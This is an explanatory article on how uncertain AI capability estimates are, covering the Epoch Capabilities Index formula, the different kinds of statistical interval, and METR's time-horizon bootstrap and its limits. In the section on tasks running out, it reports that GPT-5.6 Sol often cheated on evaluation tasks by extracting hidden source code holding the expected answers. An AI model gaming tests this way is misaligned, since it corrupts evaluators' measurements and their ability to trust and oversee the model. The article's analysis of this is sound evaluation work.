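# How Uncertain Are Capability Estimates for AI Models Unlike Those Already Measured?

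## What a capability estimate is and what its interval claims

A capability estimate is a measure of how able an AI model is, inferred from indirect evidence instead of a direct test. Researchers normally measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. When a model has few or no results, they use an estimator, a statistical procedure that produces an estimate from scores on other benchmarks or from facts about the model, such as the amount of computation used to train it. They fit the estimator on reference models, whose results are known, and then apply it to the target model, whose ability they want to estimate.

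The estimate should come with an interval, a range of values with a probability attached. Several kinds of interval fit that description but mean different things, so a reader who confuses them can badly misjudge how much anyone knows about a new model.

### Why estimate instead of test

Testing is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 in fees to run one agent, meaning a language model plus the software that lets it take actions, through eight benchmarks. A single run in one configuration on SWE-bench Multimodal, one of the costlier software-engineering benchmarks, costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive of the three models in *EarlyEval* (2026). The average cost of the related benchmark SWE-bench Verified has stayed about level, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), but some models now cost thousands of dollars to test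 on it, which is hard on small academic groups.

Most pairings of a model with a benchmark have no published score. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collects published scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, and they cover only 23.3% of the possible pairs. The raw collection, before the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores were removed, had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, and scores for 7.6% of the pairs. A new model starts with few scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes a widely used capability index, gives no value to a model with fewer than four benchmark results. Even well-known models lack some scores. On Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, for example, the Google DeepMind model in the comparison has no score for chess puzzles.

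Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer keeps in-house, but they can estimate its capability without running it if someone has published a few of its scores or its training budget.

### Inputs and outputs

The first kind of input is scores on other benchmarks. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) formally defines the problem as one where the target model has no responses on a task, so its performance must be predicted from its responses to other tasks and other models' responses to this one. BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's estimator, treats this as filling in a table with models as rows and benchmarks as columns. It converts percentage scores to log-odds, puts every benchmark on a common scale, and fits an overall level, an offset for each model, an offset for each benchmark, and two further factors for patterns of strength and weakness. This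 works because scores on different benchmarks are correlated, and two factors explain over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they share.

Predictions of a model's scores become much more accurate when a few of its scores are already known. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, using only each model's known scores and models released before it. The median error was 9.20 percentage points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. However, they count the known scores as zero errors, so part of that improvement doesn't come from better prediction.

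The second kind of input is metadata: training compute, parameter count, amount of training data, release date and developer. When a model has no scores, metadata is the only input available. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, often approximated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model learns from). *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) splits the path from compute to score into two steps. The first goes from compute to a few general capability measures, and the second goes from those measures to performance on a given task. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, the first step is close to a straight line in the logarithm of compute, but the line differs greatly between families. A tenfold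 increase in compute adds 0.52 to the main capability measure in the Llama-2 family and only 0.13 in the OPT family, so knowing a model's compute but not its recipe leaves much uncertainty about its capability. The second step does not need compute, so the method also works for a model like GPT-4, whose developer never disclosed its training compute.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) predicts a model's performance from its parameter count, its number of training tokens, and a latent variable for its model family, which represents whatever the family's training recipe contributes. The method can then predict a large model's performance from smaller models in the same family.

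A capability estimate is either a prediction on a concrete measure, such as a score or a time horizon, or a capability index, which is one number per model that summarises many benchmarks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The index and the horizon are closely related. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted a straight line from its capability index to the logarithm of the time horizon and found an R² of 0.85, which means the line accounts for 85% of the variation. On that line, a gain of 0.19 capability units doubles the horizon, so an error that looks small in the index can be large in hours of work.

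### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The work by Ho and colleagues underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They combined 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, without running a single new test. Epoch compares the result to chess ratings: each model has a capability, as a player has an Elo rating, and each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale, as a chess puzzle can. Each benchmark also has a slope. One logistic formula ties them together:

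expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The score rises towards 100% as capability increases and falls towards zero as it decreases, at a rate set by the slope. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

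| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same curves are used in reverse to estimate capability from a score. Near the midpoint, one index point changes the expected score by 2 percentage points on WeirdML and a little over 5 on ARC-AGI. If luck or an odd prompt shifts a test result by 5 percentage points, the inferred capability therefore shifts by 2.5 index points on WeirdML and about 1 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI's steeper curve gives more precise estimates, but only for models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML gives some information over a much wider range.

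The formula gives an expected score, and models' actual scores scatter around it. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than their capability index implies on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. They acknowledge that using one number per model is a simplification. A benchmark score predicted from the index is therefore uncertain because of this scatter as well as the uncertainty in the index.

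### An invented example

This made-up example illustrates the intervals using eight reference models, each with a capability index. The base-10 logarithms of their training compute are 24.3, 24.5, 24.7, 24.9, 25.1, 25.3, 25.5 and 25.7, so the smallest took about 2 × 10^24 operations and the largest about 5 × 10^25. A straight line fitted to the eight points rises by 8 index points for every tenfold increase in compute and passes through 140 at 10^25 operations. The residual standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between the models and the line, is 3 points.

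Training the target model took 10^26 operations, twice as many as the largest reference model, and the target model has no scores. The line predicts an index of 148 for it. How far off might that estimate be?

### Three intervals that look alike

Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a course unit on fitting straight lines, distinguishes between two kinds of interval. A confidence interval gives a range for the average response at a given input value, which in the example is the average index of all models that take 10^26 operations to train. A prediction interval gives a range for the response of a single new case, which here is the index of this particular model.

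Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* sets the two formulas side by side. With n reference models, residual standard deviation s, an input x for the target, x̄ for the average input of the reference models and a multiplier t that depends on the chosen probability, they are:

confidence interval: estimate ± t × s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

prediction interval: estimate ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

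The only difference is the 1 under the root, which represents the scatter of individual models around the line. This scatter would remain even if the line were known exactly. The other two terms represent uncertainty about where the line is, and they shrink as more reference models are added.

In the example, t is 1.94 for a 90% interval. At 10^25, the middle of the reference models, the confidence interval is ±2.1 points and the prediction interval is ±6.2. At 10^26, they are ±4.9 and ±7.6. The target model's 90% prediction interval therefore runs from about 140 to 156, while the confidence interval runs only from 143 to 153. With thousands of reference models, the confidence interval would shrink to almost nothing, but the prediction interval would still be about ±4.9 because models with the same compute would still differ.

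If the straight line holds and the scatter is normal, someone who reports the line's 90% confidence interval as the range for a new model would capture that model's index only 46% of the time at 10^25 and 74% of the time at 10^26. The shortfall is larger in the middle of the data, where the line is best known and its confidence interval is narrowest.

The same mistake is easy to make with real figures. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of leading models has grown by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That interval is for the average growth rate, so it could be correct even if the next release is well above or below the trend.

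The intervals that Epoch AI publishes with the ECI are of another kind, Bayesian credible intervals. Given the scores and the assumptions of the statistical model, the value lies in the range with the stated probability. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 at 147.06, with a 90% interval from 145.34 to 148.51. Since o3 has already taken the tests, the width of its interval depends on how precisely its own scores determine its index. The interval does not show how closely anyone could have predicted that index from o3's compute before the tests. In the invented example, every reference model could have an interval as narrow as o3's, and the range for the untested target would still be 15 points wide.

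Bayesian methods can also produce prediction intervals if they end by drawing a score. Cai and colleagues draw a plausible set of values for their estimator's parameters, then a plausible value for the hidden quantity of the target's family, and then a score based on both. They repeat this many times and cut off the tails of the resulting scores. Without the last draw, they would have a range only for the expected score. The last draw adds the scatter of individual scores around the expected score, as the 1 under the root does. They report that the width of their intervals comes mainly from this scatter rather than from estimation error. Adding reference models would therefore not narrow such intervals much, though better facts about the target might.

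The multiple-regression version of Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* says that the textbook formula applies only within the scope of the model, roughly the range of inputs that the data cover, and that it depends strongly on normally distributed errors. The invented target lies outside that range, so ±7.6 is the right width only if the line continues unchanged to 10^26, which data from the eight reference models cannot confirm.

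### Coverage

The test of an interval estimate is its coverage, the share of such intervals that contain the true value. Nobody can observe the true value of a capability index directly, so in practice researchers compare each interval with the index the model receives after taking the tests. If an estimator gives 90% intervals for a hundred new models, about ninety of the later results should fall inside their intervals.

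A 90% interval may not contain the true value 90% of the time. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested language models on forecasting numerical quantities with 90% intervals, and none reached that level of coverage. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, covered 79.1% of the true values, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, covered 61.5%. These were language models making forecasts, not statistical estimators of capability, but the probability attached to a capability estimate also has to be checked against outcomes.

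An interval's width is no substitute for that check. A narrow interval may come from good information or from an unexamined assumption, such as a line that never bends, and the width doesn't show which. A wide interval is not better by itself, since a range from 0 to 300 would contain almost any index but be useless. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026), which deals with equations fitted to data and then used beyond it, therefore reports coverage and width together, along with an interval score that combines them. Lower scores are better. The score is usually the width plus a penalty if the value falls outside the interval, and for a 90% interval the penalty is 20 times the distance by which it falls outside.

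If the invented target's index turns out to be 150, both intervals contain it, and the confidence interval has the better (lower) score, 9.9 against 15.3. If the index turns out to be 158, both intervals miss it, and the prediction interval has the better score, about 62 against 111. Because one result can favour the wrong interval, judging a method takes many results that are reasonably independent. Cai and colleagues report that nearly all of their 95% intervals contained the observed scores. This is encouraging, but they tested only about ten withheld models on up to twelve benchmarks each, and every withheld model had a smaller variant in the data.

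An estimator's average coverage can also hide poor coverage for some groups of models. Its intervals might cover 90% of all past models by covering nearly every small one and far too few of the largest, which are the ones that resemble the target. Checking coverage separately within each range of compute would reveal this. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) does a similar check on an upper boundary it fits to the scores that models reach at each level of compute. Within each range, it compares the share of models at or below the boundary with the intended share. Past coverage carries over to a new model only if that model could have been any one of the past cases, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. This assumption is doubtful for a model with twice the compute of any in the reference set.

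## Why the interval widens when a model outruns the tests

When a prediction is doubtful, testing the model narrows the interval only if some of the problems are hard for it. A model that answers almost everything correctly is clearly better than the benchmark was built to measure, but its score gives little idea of how much better.

### From a score to an error in the index

Under Epoch's formula, one more index point of capability raises the expected score, p, by slope × p × (1 − p). With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, that is about 5 percentage points when p is 50% but only 0.2 percentage points when p is 99%.

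Actual scores scatter around the curve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each benchmark a noise level σ, which is the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%, and assumes that the noise shrinks towards either end of the scale:

standard deviation of the score = 2σ × √(p(1 − p))

Dividing this by the steepness of the curve converts it into an error in capability:

error in capability ≈ 2σ / (slope × √(p(1 − p)))

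As p approaches 100%, the noise and the steepness both fall toward zero, but the steepness falls faster, so the error grows without limit. The table uses ARC-AGI's slope and a σ of 0.1, the middle of the range that Epoch assumes for a typical benchmark before looking at the data.

| Score | Noise in the score (percentage points) | Error in the index (one standard deviation) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
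| 50% | 10 | 1.9 | ±3.1 |
| 80% | 8 | 2.4 | ±3.9 |
| 95% | 4.4 | 4.4 | ±7.2 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.6 | ±15.7 |

In the invented example, the target model's estimated capability from training compute alone was 148 ± 7.6. Suppose the model is then run on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of 134. A model at 148 should score 95%, and an estimate from that score alone has a range of ±7.2, only slightly narrower than the one from compute. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 126, the model should score 99%, and the range from that score alone is twice as wide as the one from compute.

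Adding easy tests doesn't help much either. If the errors are independent, the information in a score p is proportional to p(1 − p), so one benchmark on which the model scores 50% gives about as much information as 25 on which it scores 99%.

All of this depends on the noise shrinking as Epoch assumes. If it stayed at 10 percentage points, the error at a score of 99% would be 48 index points instead of 9.6. It also depends on a sufficiently capable model getting every question right, but real benchmarks contain faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong on one question in a hundred, a perfect model scores 99%, so that score is compatible with any capability above a certain level. METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons, faces the same problem. A METR researcher points out that scores on a benchmark with broken tasks could level off at 98%, in which case every model's 99%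 time horizon would be measured as zero.

### What Epoch's interval contains

Epoch uses Bayesian statistics to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise at the same time. It starts with priors, which are ranges of plausible values set before looking at the scores. The priors for capability and difficulty are flat and very wide. Each benchmark has its own slope and noise level, but Epoch estimates the typical values from all the benchmarks together, so the estimates for a benchmark with few scores depend partly on scores from the others.

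Epoch represents each score with a beta distribution, which is confined to values between 0 and 1. Its mean is the expected score, and its spread follows the noise formula above. Since a beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, Epoch counts a perfect score as 99.9%. A sampling program then draws thousands of sets of values that fit both the scores and the priors. A model's published index is the average of its draws, and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The fit does not use compute, release date or developer.

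Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they anchor the scale. Their capability is still uncertain, but rescaling every draw to fit them moves that uncertainty into the other models' intervals, which describe each model's position relative to these two. This matters more for models far above GPT-5. If the distance between the two anchors on the original scale is off by 5%, a model at 170 moves by one index point, even if its distance from GPT-5 on that scale stays the same.

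Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after putting them on a common scale. A model that scores above 90% on everything gets no index, however many tests it has taken. The rule is sensible because it keeps the worst rows of the table out of the published index. At the limit, four independent scores of 90% give a range of about ±2.6 points, with the slope and noise used above. But a very strong model may get no index until harder benchmarks are available.

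Once a model qualifies, Epoch AI keeps all its scores, including those near the ceiling, where the shrinking noise can distort the estimates. Suppose faulty questions cap a benchmark at 95%. A model 30 index points above the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 99.8%, with noise of less than one percentage point. Its actual score of 95% is then more than five standard deviations too low. To fit that score, the model's estimated capability has to fall or the benchmark's estimates have to change, even though a score at the ceiling should carry almost no weight.

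The interval also rests on the assumption that one number describes a model. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* relaxes this assumption by recalculating capability from the mathematics or software benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as expected of a 160 model, and worse elsewhere. Epoch calculates these domain figures by least squares, the method it formerly used for the whole index. It gets the interval partly by bootstrapping, which means redrawing each model's benchmark results at random, with replacement, and refitting. This shows how much the estimate depends on which benchmarks the model was tested on, which matters for a model near the ceiling because its index may rest on the few hard benchmarks left.

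A refit by researchers outside Epoch used four skill scales, which they named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic capabilities and legacy question-answering. It predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. But only 6% of the pairings of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and without extra assumptions, repeated sampling runs arrived at different sets of scales. The researchers then assumed that human experts do at least as well as less skilled people on every scale, and that each release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs settled on a second solution that fitted the scores equally well. It placed the human comparison groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic scale but left the strongest models in the same positions.

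An interval computed within one of these solutions doesn't account for the other. Epoch checks that its sampling runs agree with one another, but agreement on a single scale can't show whether a single scale is right. The refit also lacks data that no interval can make up for. Nobody had run current leading models on the eight benchmarks that best define the legacy scale, so those models' positions on it come from the assumptions.

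### How METR puts an interval on a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which avoids an arbitrary scale by using human working time. METR's second task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

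probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar problems. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of sixteen times.

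METR calculates the interval with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks in the same way. It refits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

Repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) calculates that if attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the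 time. The actual figure is 83%. The width of the interval therefore depends mainly on how many different tasks are near the model's limit, and running the same tasks more often would barely narrow it.

Few tasks are that long, and none is longer than 30 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the values in METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
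|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 5.1 |

For Opus 4.6, the lower limit is still only a little over a factor of two below the estimate, but the upper limit is twice the length of the longest task. This is because the fitted curve is shallow, with an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of 12 hours. It still predicts a 37% success rate at 30 hours, and METR has no tasks longer than that to show where the model fails. When a resampled dataset happens to include more of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 solved, the 50% horizon therefore becomes much longer, with no data from longer tasks to limit the increase.

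Adding tasks can lower the upper limit of an interval. On METR's first suite, of about 170 tasks, the interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On the larger suite, and after a correction to the fitting method, the upper limit is half as high. The estimates also changed when METR (2026) switched suites in January. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

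### What the bootstrap leaves out

METR reviewed its modelling in March 2026, using Opus 4.6 as the main case because it was closest to the limit of what the suite could measure. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them. The model's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone, a difference of almost five hours. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. The success rate on one of them rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the gap just shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate, which seems right.

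The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimate, and better performance on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although this was strictly better performance than the real model's. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so an occasional careless failure there has a large effect on the fit. Such failures make the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. Removing them allows a steeper curve, with a lower 50% horizon.

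METR tried eleven alternatives, including curves with a small built-in failure rate, rolling averages and a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model. Their estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results from the others. The logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

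The human times are also noisy, and this is the least certain part of the review. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks that nobody completed under timed conditions, METR uses estimated lengths, 80% of which fall within a factor of four. Overestimates are bound to be over-represented among the tasks labelled longest, so the noise probably pushes up the horizons of the strongest models.

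To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, METR added more noise, measured how the horizon changed as the noise increased, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is shaky because doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR cannot rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

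The last item was a mistake in the fitting procedure. Until 3 March 2026, the procedure included regularisation, a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The bootstrap could not have revealed the error because every refit repeated it.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Does the interval allow for it? |
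|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Luck in individual attempts | Part of the same interval | Yes |
| Public tasks in the suite | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them | Only as a chance effect of task selection |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | No |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models | No |
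| Regularisation, now fixed | Up to 20% too high for recent models | No |

An interval that allowed for all of these sources of error would be wider than the published one, and would probably sit lower because the errors mostly point the same way. METR takes some reassurance from finding that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside the published intervals, and most of the changes do when made one at a time. But a value can fall inside an interval that doesn't allow for the error behind it. When METR applied the noise correction to the private tasks alone, its standard curve gave 5 hours 20 minutes, right at the lower limit, and a curve with a built-in failure rate gave 5 hours 9 minutes, just below it.

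Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time and used a flexible curve instead, which predicted held-out results better. Their curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks across that range are about equally hard for AI. This substantially changed the estimates for weaker models, those with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and moved some outside METR's 95% intervals. At the upper end, where the recent models are, the curve is close to a straight line up to the length of the longest tasks.

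The interval also leaves out uncertainty from METR's conventions. When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, and an ordinary average would be about 25% higher. Faster people would give shorter times. Choices like these shift all models together, so they matter less for comparing two models than for reading a horizon as hours of work. The luck of task selection also shifts models together, though less completely, because they all attempt the same suite. The choice of domain matters much more. METR found horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and an interval for software doesn't reflect that difference.

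### When the tasks run out

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing task suite. If it had published the usual bootstrap interval, the upper limit would have come almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June, was harder still to place. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The horizon depends on what one does with those attempts:

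| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, but the tasks it was inferred from were at most 30 hours long. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so little data constrained the curve. None of the intervals accounts for the uncertainty in choosing between the three rules. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and judged from them that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

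A lower bound is the right estimate to report when the evidence limits capability only from below. Suppose the invented target model scores 99% on the benchmark with a difficulty of 126. Under Epoch's noise model, with σ at 0.1, a model with an index of 138 would score that high only about one time in twenty. The score therefore supports a claim of "at least 138". An upper limit would also require assuming that a stronger model would have scored even closer to 100%, and one or two faulty questions would make that assumption false.

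For GPT-5.6 Sol, even the lower bound depends on how METR treats cheating. It is 5 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and 13 if METR leaves them out. The cautious choice is 5 hours, because no disputed attempt then counts as a success. By contrast, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 is 10.4 hours, well within the range of the tasks, so reporting only "at least 2.7 hours" would leave out useful information.

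Anyone who uses such results to estimate other models has to treat them as lower bounds. Entering Claude Mythos Preview in a trend line as exactly 16 hours would make progress look slower than it was, and leaving it out would drop one of the strongest models from the reference set. Statisticians call such a value censored, and standard methods can fit a line to censored data using only the fact that the true value is above the bound.

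Another option is to give a rough range, as long as those giving it are open about having used judgement. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks the model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Astra nearly reached the suite's ceiling, and the paper reports a 50% horizon somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes.

The lasting remedy is to add harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays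 a report by MIT Technology Review.

Longer tasks can show where a model's success rate falls, but they add their own uncertainty. Their lengths are estimates, so the noise in human times, which METR's earlier intervals ignored, is likely to matter more. Nguyen and Fithian had also warned in October that difficulty might not keep rising in a straight line on longer tasks. It could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and a given gain in the horizon would then reflect a smaller gain in ability than it seems to.

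Tests can also be too hard. In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The error formula is symmetrical, so a score of 1% gives as imprecise an estimate of a model's ability as a score of 99%, and a task that every model fails sets only an upper bound on what they can do.

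## How distance from known models widens the interval

Before a model has been tested, the width of the interval around its capability estimate depends largely on how closely it resembles models that have been. Statisticians can measure that resemblance in several ways, and each gives a different width.

### Distance along a fitted line

The ordinary regression formula already contains a measure of distance. Written as a variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, it is:

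prediction variance = s² × (1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx)

Sxx, the sum of the squared distances between the reference models and their average, is 1.68 in the invented example. In the formula, the 1 represents the scatter of individual models, and 1/n represents error in the line's height. The last term represents error in the line's slope and is the only one that depends on the target.

| Training compute | Estimate | Variance from scatter | From height | From slope | Standard deviation | 90% interval |
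|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 140 | 9 | 1.1 | 0 | 3.2 | ±6.2 |
| 10^26 | 148 | 9 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 3.9 | ±7.6 |
| 10^27 | 156 | 9 | 1.1 | 21.4 | 5.6 | ±10.9 |

The slope of 8 points per tenfold increase in compute has a standard error of 2.3 points. This contributes 2.3 points of error at 10^26, one factor of ten above the average, and 4.6 points at 10^27. The interval widens slowly at first because the scatter, which is the same at every level of compute, is still the larger source of error. A model with twice the compute of the largest reference model has an interval about a quarter wider than one in the middle of the data. Much further out, each extra factor of ten adds about 4.5 points to each side of the interval.

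More reference models narrow the interval, but how much depends on their position. If the residual standard deviation stays at 3, adding a ninth model at 10^25 narrows the interval at 10^27 only from ±10.9 to ±10.6. Adding it at 10^26 instead narrows the interval to ±9.0, because a point far from the average makes the slope estimate much more precise.

### Several features at once

With more than one feature, the slope term becomes a Mahalanobis distance, D, which measures how far the target is from the average reference model relative to how the features vary together:

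D² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄)

prediction variance = s² × (1 + 1/n + D² / (n − 1))

Here x is the list of the target's features, and S is the table of the features' variances and covariances among the reference models. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations between the target and the reference models' average. It is 2.0 for the invented target at 10^26 and 4.1 for a model at 10^27.

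The covariances matter because features tend to move together. Suppose the eight reference models are described by parameter count and training tokens instead of compute, and their logarithms have a correlation of 0.9 because developers usually train larger models on more data. A target one standard deviation above average on both has a D of 1.0 and a 90% interval of ±6.8. A target one standard deviation above average in parameters and one below in tokens has a D of 4.5 and an interval of ±12.1. Checking each feature's range separately would find nothing unusual about the second target, but no reference model combines so many parameters with so little data.

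The distance also depends on the scale used to measure compute. A model trained with 10^27 operations is 4.1 standard deviations from the average reference model on a logarithmic scale, but 58 in raw operations. The target at 10^26 is 2.0 standard deviations away on the logarithmic scale and 5.0 in raw operations. The right scale is the one on which capability follows a straight line. For compute, that appears to be the logarithmic scale, at least within model families, as Ruan and colleagues found.

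The choice of features matters even more, because a feature left out contributes nothing to D. If compute is the only feature, a model trained with 10^25 operations by an entirely new method is at distance zero. But eight reference models are too few to estimate many coefficients, so D can't include every available feature. If the target has some scores, an estimator can use them to measure its similarity to other models, as BenchPress does. All these distances require knowing the target's features, and its compute is often unknown.

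### A distance that levels off

A Gaussian process doesn't commit to a straight line. It assumes that models with similar features have similar capabilities, and that the similarity fades with distance. A common choice for the correlation between two models' underlying capabilities is

correlation = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between them and ℓ is a length that sets how quickly the correlation fades. The prediction variance for a new model is

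prediction variance = τ² + s² − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

Here τ is the standard deviation of capability before we look at any reference model, and s is again the scatter of individual models. K holds the covariances among the reference models, k holds their covariances with the target, and I is the identity matrix. The subtracted term is the amount by which the reference models reduce the variance. Far from the data, k shrinks to zero, so this term disappears and the variance levels off at τ² + s².

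The table shows this for the invented example, with τ set to 10 points, s to 3 points and ℓ to a factor of ten in compute.

| Training compute | Straight line | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | ±6.2 | ±5.5 |
| 10^26 | ±7.6 | ±7.7 |
| 10^27 | ±10.9 | ±15.1 |
| Much further out | Grows without limit | ±17.2 |

The two methods give nearly the same interval close to the data. At 10^27, the Gaussian process gives a much wider interval because it doesn't assume that the line continues. But how wide that interval can get depends on the choice of τ. With τ at 5 points instead of 10, it would never exceed ±9.6, which is narrower than the straight line's interval at 10^27. Eight reference models provide little evidence about which value of τ is right.

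As distance from the data grows, the estimate also returns to the value the process assumed before seeing any data. If that value was a constant 140, the process would predict an index of 140 for a model with 10^29 operations, lower than for some models with a thousandth as many operations. The usual remedy is to build a rising line into the process, but if the line's slope is uncertain, the variance again grows without limit.

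### Distance by family

Some of what separates models is hard to express as a number. Two models can have the same compute but differ in architecture, data and later training, and Cai and colleagues handle this by giving each family a latent efficiency, meaning its ability to turn size and data into skill:

skill = family efficiency + β × features

The features are the logarithms of parameter count and training tokens, and the product of those logarithms. The fit has four skills: mathematics, instruction following, common-sense reasoning and logical reasoning. A benchmark's expected score depends on a weighted combination of these skills. The efficiency for each skill is normally distributed across families.

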